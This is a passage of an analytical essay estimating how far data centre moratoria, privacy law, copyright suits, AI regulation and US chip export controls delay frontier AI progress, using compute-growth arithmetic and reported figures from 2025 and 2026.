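Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but has often criticised misleading claims about data centres, reports a much smaller delay. He cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic, so the true delay could be even shorter.

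With *G* at 3, Narayanan's estimate of a 5 to 10 hour delay means that about 0.06 to 0.13 percent of compute is missing. A simple calculation for an average state gives a much larger loss. If the country's new compute were split evenly among the fifty states, each would receive 2 percent. Because total compute triples in a year, two thirds of the compute at the end of the year is new, so losing one state's share would leave the country missing about 1.3 percent. The formula converts this to a delay of about four and a half days, 10 to 20 times Narayanan's estimate.

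Narayanan must have used assumptions that make the effect smaller, and several are plausible. The most important may be that the ban ends. The state then goes back to building its usual share, so the country is missing a fixed number of chips, which matter less each year. The delay falls from four and a half days to a day and a half after one year, and to about 12 hours after two. This alone could explain an estimate of 5 to 10 hours for the effect on progress a few years away.

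The blocked buildings may also matter less to frontier research than the average data centre. Masley thinks frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no successful block on any of them. He expects bans mainly to make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users. In a state with no such campus, a ban might have almost no effect on training. But Whitfill and colleagues, following an estimate by Epoch AI, assumed that training takes only about a tenth of the compute OpenAI uses for research and development. If some of the experiments that use the rest run elsewhere, frontier research depends on more sites than the campuses Masley counts.

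The estimate falls again if algorithms can improve without extra compute. If they can, and the blocked buildings would have been a quarter as useful to frontier research as the average new building, the initial delay is about 12 hours, even before the missing share starts to shrink.

Narayanan's figure is therefore believable for an average state, but it doesn't apply to every state. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to order a statewide moratorium on very large data centres. The order will last up to a year, according to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. The delay any such order causes depends on how much frontier computing the state would otherwise have gained. For a state that would have received a fifth of the country's new compute, the same simple calculation gives an initial delay of almost seven weeks.

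A one-year national ban on all new compute would stop growth, and the formula gives a delay of exactly one year. That is about 80 times the four and a half days for a single state, not fifty times, because each further loss takes a larger share of what is left. The real difference would probably be greater, since a developer that one state turns away can build in another, but a national ban would force it to go abroad or wait.

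## Local opposition to data centres in the United States

American disputes over data centres are the largest current test of Grace's argument. Most opponents are not trying to slow AI. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) reports that DeKalb County in Georgia paused data centre development for 100 days in July 2025, citing diesel emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electricity rates. These complaints would apply equally to a data centre used for streaming films. If such opposition delays frontier AI, it does so by accident, as Grace expects most ignorant obstruction to do.

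Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, has identified 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

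### What the counts of blocked projects measure

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that quarter. The group counted 45 such projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. TechSpot notes that these made up more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period.

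In a newer count, Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion. Johnson gives the value of all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, presumably a misprint for $271 billion. Relae's figure covers only projects that stopped, while Data Center Watch also includes delays, so the fall from 75 to 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition is fading.

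Data Center Watch's public summary doesn't define "blocked or delayed", so the category may include both projects that a council rejected and projects that lost only two months to a postponed hearing. The group sells the project-level data separately.

Counts of cancelled projects are much smaller than counts of all disrupted projects. The research service Heatmap Pro found that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 25 projects in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch's count for the first quarter of 2026 matched its count for all of 2025, which suggests a 2025 total of about 75. If the two lists cover similar projects, developers cancelled about a third of those that opponents disrupted.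 Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) found more than 20 further cancellations in the first few months of 2026, which gives a similar ratio.

The share of projects in trouble may also look higher than it is. In the second quarter of 2025, Data Center Watch found that opponents had blocked or delayed two-thirds of the projects it was tracking, Fortune (2026) reported. If a tracker adds projects mainly when residents object to them, that share will be high even if most data centres meet little resistance. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) maps 720 American data centres that are planned or under construction. The 45 projects from the second quarter would be about 6 percent of that number.

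The dollar values are also hard to interpret. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* adds up the values that developers have publicly disclosed, which can include projects they never build. AI developers lose nothing when a town blocks a project that had no customer or power supply. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due worldwide that year showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). (A gigawatt, or GW, is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so much of that capacity was already late or had never been a firm plan.

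Data Center Watch's counts are good evidence that opposition is growing, but they can't measure how much it has reduced computing power. Its summary gives no number for projects that were speculative, or for projects that moved and went ahead elsewhere.

### Three hundred moratoria and three delayed projects

Bommarito's survey is the most detailed source on local moratoria. By April 2026 he had found at least 222 communities in 30 states that had enacted one. The total includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, but data centres account for most of it. The pace was rising quickly. Of the 213 with known dates, 59 were from 2025 and 130 were from the first four months of 2026.

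By the end of October there were more than 300 local data centre moratoria, according to Davis and Olson. Their monthly chart, which uses later data from Bommarito, shows 173 new ones in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. In August the National League of Cities knew of only 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or permanent ban, though the true number was probably higher, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Bommarito worked from an archive of about 4,400 original documents, so he probably found more of the moratoria.

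Many of the moratoria are badly drafted. Bommarito analysed 348 texts and found that 59 percent did not define the use they restricted and 77 percent had no exemptions. Fewer than a quarter contained the written findings that courts expect. A pause on undefined "data centers" might apply to a hospital's server room, or a court might strike it down.

Local governments in Pennsylvania and Virginia can't impose moratoria. Loudoun County in Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, concluded that a blanket pause would be unlawful. Instead, it ended developers' automatic right to build data centres and required special approval for each one.

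The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure the effect of local restrictions by checking projects one at a time. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, recall the firm's September estimate that about 20 GW of planned capacity lay in areas with local restrictions, but only 1.5 GW faced a delay. By mid-October the estimate was 2.3 GW out of about 21 GW, all in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other moratoria tended not to cover a project's site or the permit it needed, or they came at the wrong time to delay it. Some projects already had legal protection, and others would not need the affected approval until after the pause had expired.

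Local moratoria on data centres expire fairly soon because most are meant to give officials time to write standards, as E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* explains. Bommarito advises councils to choose a length of six months to a year where state law sets no limit, because courts most often uphold moratoria of that length.

This is some evidence against the claim that obstruction doesn't need discernment. Councils could delay a project without understanding how a language model works, but they needed to know which permit the developer still lacked and when the developer would apply for it. A council that got this wrong usually delayed nothing. A few delays are enough to support Grace's claim, but the 300 votes delayed only three projects.

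SemiAnalysis may be missing some of the effect. Its audit covers moratoria, so it leaves out projects that councils refused individually. This probably helps explain why Data Center Watch's lists are so much longer. The audit also can't count campuses that developers decided not to propose because they expected opposition. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to subscribers and argues openly against pessimists, but it tracks individual buildings, so its estimate has a firmer basis than a total of announced dollar values.

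### New York and Texas

State governments can affect many more projects at once. New York's order of 14 July 2026 stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Governor Kathy Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The order exempts some data centres, such as those that mainly serve medical care or education.

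New York's moratorium applies to expansions as well as new sites, but only where the permit application was incomplete (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that it has delayed nearly 1 GW. Requests to connect nearly 12 GW to the state's grid were pending in May (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, 2026), but most of that was presumably speculative or too far off to need a permit within the year.

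The Texas action is harder to classify, and news stories have called it both an audit and a moratorium. It began as an audit on 3 August 2026. In a letter, the Office of the Texas Governor (2026) told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit all data centres applying for a grid connection before approving any more. The headline of *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) was broader and seemed to mean that every project would stop until the audit was complete. ERCOT then suspended notices due on 7 August, in which it would have told large projects how it had classified them, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

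On 21 September Governor Greg Abbott extended the hold to environmental permits, as Cobler reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). This closed off a way around the first order. A developer that can't get a grid connection can generate its own electricity from gas, but the turbines need environmental permits.

The second hold was incomplete and brief. FracTracker and Public Citizen, two campaign groups, found that Texas regulators took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The state had resumed its reviews by 18 November, as Scripps News reported in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

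An audit held up new grid connections in Texas, and for about eight weeks the state also had a partial moratorium on environmental permits. Texas did not ban construction, so projects with all their approvals could keep building.

The audit was still under way in early December, and ERCOT planned to file its report on 10 December. Barkin and colleagues note that filing it doesn't by itself restart approvals. The permit pause could also return. Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, calls Abbott the outgoing governor. His challenger, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature passes a law that protects household bills and gives communities a say. If she takes office and keeps that promise, approvals could stop until the regular session ends on 31 May 2027, or longer.

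On 9 October, Oregon went further than Texas in one respect by freezing air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 nominees for governor in ten states with large building plans and found that nine wanted a pause on new construction, while 11 wanted only conditions, such as making developers pay for grid upgrades. Both parties' nominees were about evenly split. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer that can pay to meet the conditions can keep building.

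### From gigawatts to days

Construction has continued to grow throughout these disputes. SemiAnalysis expects data centres worldwide to add more than 50 GW of capacity in 2027, about as much as had been built by the end of 2024 (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026, *Datacenters 2027*). Davis and Olson present this as an American figure, but the American part is about 38 GW. Roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states was already under construction by November, so the opposition of 2026 came too late to have much effect on 2027.

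S&P Global expects American data centres to draw 82.3 GW from utilities in 2026. If that is the installed total, New York's missing gigawatt is 1.2 percent of it. By the formula for lost compute, this loss delays the country's computing power by about four days if compute triples every year. As a rough check, a world that adds 50 GW a year adds about one gigawatt a week.

The four-day estimate may be too low because the 82.3 GW includes ordinary business computing and because new sites hold newer chips that do more work per watt. If AI accounts for only a third of the total, the delay is about 12 days. Either delay shrinks as developers build elsewhere.

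The same method gives rough figures for other obstacles. The installed total for 2028 below is S&P Global's figure for 2026 plus SemiAnalysis's forecasts of American growth in 2027 and 2028. The two firms don't measure exactly the same thing, so the results are only good enough to compare sizes.

| Obstacle | Capacity missing | Installed total | Delay if compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
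| New York's order | 1 GW | 82.3 GW | 4 days |
| Local moratoria, by SemiAnalysis's count | 2.3 GW | 82.3 GW | 9 days |
| Texas loses three months of its 2028 growth | 4.7 GW | 182.5 GW | 9 days |
| Texas loses all of its 2028 growth | 18.7 GW | 182.5 GW | 5 weeks |
| The country loses all of its 2028 growth | 62.2 GW | 182.5 GW | 4.6 months |

SemiAnalysis expects Texas to provide close to 30 percent of the country's new capacity in 2028. Most of the sites due in 2028 were not yet under construction in November 2026, so they still need approvals that a state can withhold. Barkin and colleagues call a long permit freeze in Texas the largest single risk to their forecast. Even so, losing a whole year of growth in Texas would cause a delay of about five weeks if nobody built replacement capacity elsewhere.

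### Where blocked projects go

Developers often build a replacement elsewhere. A data centre can do the same work in the next county or state if it has enough electricity and a fast network connection. Relocation delays the project by an amount that depends on how far along the second site already is. If a New York project moves to Ohio and opens three months late instead of a year late, the country's computing power is four days behind schedule for those three months and then catches up.

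Local vetoes can matter little to a large company. In Georgia, at least 24 counties and cities had paused data centres by April 2026, according to Bommarito, but Microsoft still got a giant campus there. Ontiveros and colleagues list that campus, along with sites in Abilene, Texas, and in Indiana, as the kind of place that produced models such as GPT-6.

Masley's view that bans will mostly not affect frontier training is plausible, partly because training doesn't require instant replies to users, so a developer can do it in a remote county that has power and a friendly council. Sites that serve users benefit more from being near cities, where there are more neighbours to object. A company also needs only a few training campuses, so it can afford to spend heavily on each, for example by paying for new power lines or offering residents credits on their electricity bills.

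But training campuses are also the largest sites and use the most power, so rules based on size are likely to cover them. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* shows that proposed state moratoria have very different size thresholds. A South Carolina bill would cover data centres from 5 megawatts, which would include many ordinary business sites. A Vermont bill starts at 100 megawatts, which would exempt most of those sites but still cover any frontier campus. Training may therefore be quite exposed to state restrictions, even if opposition from a single town poses little threat to it.

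How much a blocked data centre delays AI progress depends on what is scarcest. Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If so, developers will have more buildings than they can fill, and the chips meant for a blocked site will go into another one with almost no delay. If buildings and power remain the main constraint, those chips will sit in a warehouse, and the figures in the table are more realistic.

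### Scarce power and nervous investors

The strongest reason to expect a larger delay is that good sites are hard to replace. A developer may wait years for a grid connection, so one that loses a connected site can't simply buy another.

Many companies plan to generate their own electricity to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59 planned data centres that would do so, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. But a gas plant gives residents another reason to object, and Axios reports that these projects also face local backlash. Opposition can therefore do more damage when the grid is full, because it blocks the main way of avoiding the queue.

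Local opposition, permit trouble and difficulty obtaining power have all delayed Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico, and Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the resulting costs, Davis and Olson report. The project is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, so these problems can delay frontier developers too. It is hard to say how much of the delay the opponents caused, since a site without enough power would have been late anyway.

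Similar doubts apply to broader estimates of delay. Sightline warned in February that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be delayed, citing community opposition, power limits and equipment shortages. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced a related claim about American capacity to a Bloomberg article about a shortage of electrical parts, which had little to do with residents. According to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, the cancellations and moratoria are real, but companies are still starting more and more projects.

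Opposition could also slow AI progress by reducing investment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called public opposition to data centres the most immediate danger to the AI boom, ahead of energy, chips and China, and reported that AI executives were privately panicking about it. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 percent. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

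Only the last of those worries is about opposition, so the fall in share prices doesn't measure the harm opponents did. But nervous lenders will charge a company more wherever it builds, even if it leaves a hostile county. Delay is also expensive, because a developer that has borrowed $10 billion at 8 percent owes $800 million in interest each year while its site sits idle.

A small effect on financing could matter more than all the local moratoria. If more expensive loans reduced the annual growth of compute from a factor of 3 to 2.9, developers would be about 12 days behind after one year and five weeks behind after three. There was little sign of such a slowdown by the end of 2026. Companies signed slightly under $1 trillion of binding data centre leases that year, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Those contracts protect projects that already have financing, so any effect of investors'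 fears should appear first in projects planned for 2028 and later.

### A national moratorium

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Sanders proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop developers from moving projects to another state. SemiAnalysis expects about three-quarters of worldwide capacity in 2027 to be in the United States, so other countries would struggle to absorb the blocked projects quickly.

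A halt to construction would also avoid the mistake that made most local moratoria harmless, because work would have to stop on every covered site, whether or not the project still needed permits.

The last row of the table gives a rough upper estimate of 4.6 months for the delay from a ban that removed all American growth in 2028. If the law exempted buildings already under construction, and this spared half of that year's capacity, the delay would be about two months. Both figures are consistent with the forecast in the post that called the bill a risky strategy.

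These delays are well below the full year that a one-year freeze on all new compute would cause, because a ban on new buildings still lets developers replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings. SemiAnalysis expects American data centre capacity to grow by about half in 2028, while the calculation assumes that compute triples, so the rest has to come from better chips and from using a larger share of capacity for AI. A ban that also covered upgrades to existing sites would come much closer to causing a full year of delay.

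## Rules on data, models and chips

Moratoria limit where AI developers can put their chips. Courts and national governments can also limit what developers train on, which models they may offer and which chips they may buy. Some of these rules have purposes that have little to do with the pace of AI, such as protecting privacy, while others are meant to hold back a rival.

### Europe's privacy law

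The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018, less than three weeks before OpenAI released its first GPT model. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. Fines can reach 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The law is meant to protect privacy, so any slowing of AI would be unintended.

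*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most alarming estimate of GDPR's effects, based on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent. Some of the apps that were never released would probably have succeeded, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total.

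These figures probably overstate the law's effect. It applied to any app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues had hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store in 2018, and the number of apps in Apple's store stayed flat in the quarter when the law took effect. But the law did cause some of the loss. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

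*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare domestic European companies with similar American ones. Two years after GDPR took effect, the European companies had cut their data storage by 26 percent and their computation by 15 percent relative to the American companies. The economists inferred that GDPR had made data about 22 percent more expensive. But data is a small part of most companies' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. If an AI developer had to cut its computing power by 0.6 percent to cover such a cost, it would fall about two days behind, assuming that computing power triples every year.

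The drop in computation is surprising because GDPR doesn't restrict computation. Companies that kept less data apparently needed less computation, so a rule on one input reduced the use of another. Frontier AI developers probably reacted less strongly. Demirer and colleagues excluded multinational companies, and among the companies they studied, the larger and more compute-intensive ones had smaller increases in the cost of data.

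Three other studies looked at innovation directly, with mixed results. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, compared American patents on AI inventions from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. They estimate that the affected countries received 10.8 percent fewer AI patents each year because of the EU's privacy law. They date the effect from 2011, when the EU announced its plans, seven years before the law applied. Deep learning grew quickly after 2011, largely in American and Chinese companies, so Europe might have fallen behind under any privacy law. They also found a negative effect when they dated it from 2016 or 2018, but that doesn't remove this problem.

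*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) compared patent applicants that were more and less exposed to the European market. The more exposed applicants filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones. Total AI patenting in the EU also seems to have fallen, and established companies became more dominant. But Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) found in a survey of German companies that the law led to more innovation, though of a less radical kind. The French labour rules had the opposite effect, removing minor inventions but not the most cited ones. There seems to be no general rule about which kind of innovation a blunt law will discourage.

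The app, cloud and patent records all end by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the businesses in them used data about their own customers, while language models learn mainly from public text. Meta's experience is more relevant. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened. It began the training about a year later. In the meantime it released Llama 3.1, then among the most capable downloadable models, so it evidently had enough other text.

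GDPR therefore probably slowed the diffusion of AI in Europe by discouraging some products that depend on personal data, and it moved some research towards different methods. There is no good evidence that it slowed frontier progress. The EU has also started to relax its position. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the Digital Omnibus, a package of legal changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would simplify the rules on personal data and AI.

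### Copyright suits

In the United States, copyright is the main legal threat to training data. Authors, newspapers and other owners have filed dozens of lawsuits against AI developers, including eight in November 2026 (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

The first major case to settle was a class action by authors against Anthropic. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training its model Claude on books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*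 (2026).

Even this settlement is small for a frontier developer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and the money it has raised at $141 billion. The settlement is about 0.2 percent of the commitments and 1 percent of the money raised. If Anthropic had bought 0.2 percent less compute to pay for it, the delay would be about 15 hours. The settlement was a heavier burden when Anthropic agreed to it in September 2025, since it was more than a tenth of the $13 billion the company had just raised.

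A trial could have cost the company far more. Claims Journal reports potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors valued the company at $183 billion at the time. Congress wrote the rules on copyright damages long before anyone trained a language model, yet those rules could have bankrupted a leading developer. This supports Grace's view that a law can obstruct a technology its drafters never considered. The case also shows how a rich company can escape by settling, since the plaintiffs preferred a certain payment to the risk of an appeal.

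The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain Claude. The company had already begun to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them, which Alsup held was lawful. Other developers have bought licences, as OpenAI did from the newspaper publisher News Corp in 2024. Developers have had to pay more for some of their data, but there is no good evidence that a copyright suit has delayed a frontier model.

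A small developer, ROSS Intelligence, fared much worse. Founded by three University of Toronto students, it built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the search engine, using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes on its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed early the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. More than five years later, on 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that the copying was not fair use. ROSS had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

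The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters against ROSS was the first by an American appeals court on whether training AI can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS's system only retrieved existing text, and the court made clear that the case was not about generative AI, which produces new text or pictures. Lawyers still expect the reasoning to come up in the pending suits against larger companies, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

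*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had still not settled whether training on copyrighted work is generally fair use in November 2026. A broad ruling against fair use could matter much more than any payment so far. Better data was a major source of progress in Patel and Han's experiments, so losing access to some of the best text would set developers back. But they could still license that text, and a developer that can spend hundreds of billions on compute can afford to pay a lot for it.

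### Blocked chatbots and AI laws

Governments can also stop a company from offering a finished model. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

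The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's block on ChatGPT to measure how much the tool had been helping programmers. They compared the output of more than 8,000 people in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, which suggests that many people found another way to reach ChatGPT.

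In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, experienced programmers did less routine work during the block, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The 50 percent drop is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a longer ban. The block affected diffusion in one country for four weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order, and the order did not bar it from working on the next model.

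Companies have also delayed products in Europe before any regulator ordered them to. Google opened its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Anthropic's Claude chatbot reached the EU in May 2024, about ten months after its public release in the United States and Britain. In September 2024 Meta refused to license the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images to people and companies based in the EU. These delays lasted months, much longer than most caused by local data centre moratoria. But in each case the company had already built the model, so Europeans waited while frontier progress continued.

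The EU's AI Act could in principle affect development too. It became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. These developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

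The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for most of these uses and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A postponement followed in 2026. Rules that don't yet apply can still discourage cautious hospitals or banks from buying AI, especially if the start date keeps moving. But the high-risk rules give frontier developers little reason to slow down, because they depend on what customers do with a model.

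Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the Act will help innovation because clear rules give companies legal certainty and earn customers' trust. They point to aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident has fallen more than a thousandfold since 1959 under increasingly strict rules. They also praise the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under supervision without being fined if they follow the agreed plan. However, they count only responsible innovation as innovation, which excludes work that violates people's rights. This may be a reasonable way to judge progress, but it can't be used to determine whether a rule delayed the most capable systems. Aviation's safety record also isn't evidence of whether strict rules slowed the development of faster aircraft.

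American states have passed laws of both kinds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Another California law covers companion chatbots, and Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. These two laws mainly restrict diffusion. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

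There is no good evidence that the AI Act or any state law has delayed a frontier model. Companies keep their development schedules secret, so a delay of a few weeks would be hard to see from outside. A long delay is unlikely, because METR's measurements show AI agents improving faster over the period when these laws began to apply. Most duties on frontier developers concern documents and tests, which staff can usually handle while training continues.

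### American chips and Chinese AI

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls on chips to try to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. These controls are the strongest case of an obstacle to compute that affects skilled, well-funded developers. The officials who designed them knew which chips mattered and why, so the controls are evidence about the effects of obstruction in general, but not about those of poorly informed obstruction.

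On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department banned companies from selling the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China without a licence. It also restricted sales of the machines and parts that Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. The Dutch government had already blocked exports to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

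Even well-informed officials left a large gap in the first rule, which covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with nearly the same computing speed as the H100 but slower links, and sold it legally for about seven months in 2023. The government closed the gap that October. Nvidia then made the much weaker H20, which the government restricted in April 2025 and allowed again in July. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

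Chips also reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made more than two million chip components that reached Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, through an intermediary. Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in data centres abroad.

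### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as the best American models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. That sum leaves out the researchers' salaries, the earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The low cost was still impressive, and some observers concluded that the export controls had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

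Part of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves a lot of computation. The engineers also wrote code that reserved part of each chip for managing communication, because the links between H800s were slow. The design is useful to any developer, but much of the communication code only made up for a handicap that the controls had created.

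DeepSeek's own accounts suggest that the controls did not speed up Chinese AI, because the extra efficiency was worth less than the missing chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed the release of another model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. American developers were also short of compute and had strong reasons to find efficient methods, so scarcity in China can't explain all of DeepSeek's ingenuity.

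The argument that the controls spurred China is stronger for chips than for models. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own products. Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The same year, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying even the chips that the United States allowed, apparently accepting less computing power in the short term to build an industry that would not depend on American permission. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, but Huang's argument could still prove right over a decade.

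Abiri thinks that technological leads in AI are too brief to be worth much, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But score gaps are hard to interpret, because two models can score similarly on a test that is too easy for both. Epoch AI instead measured the gap in time, and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

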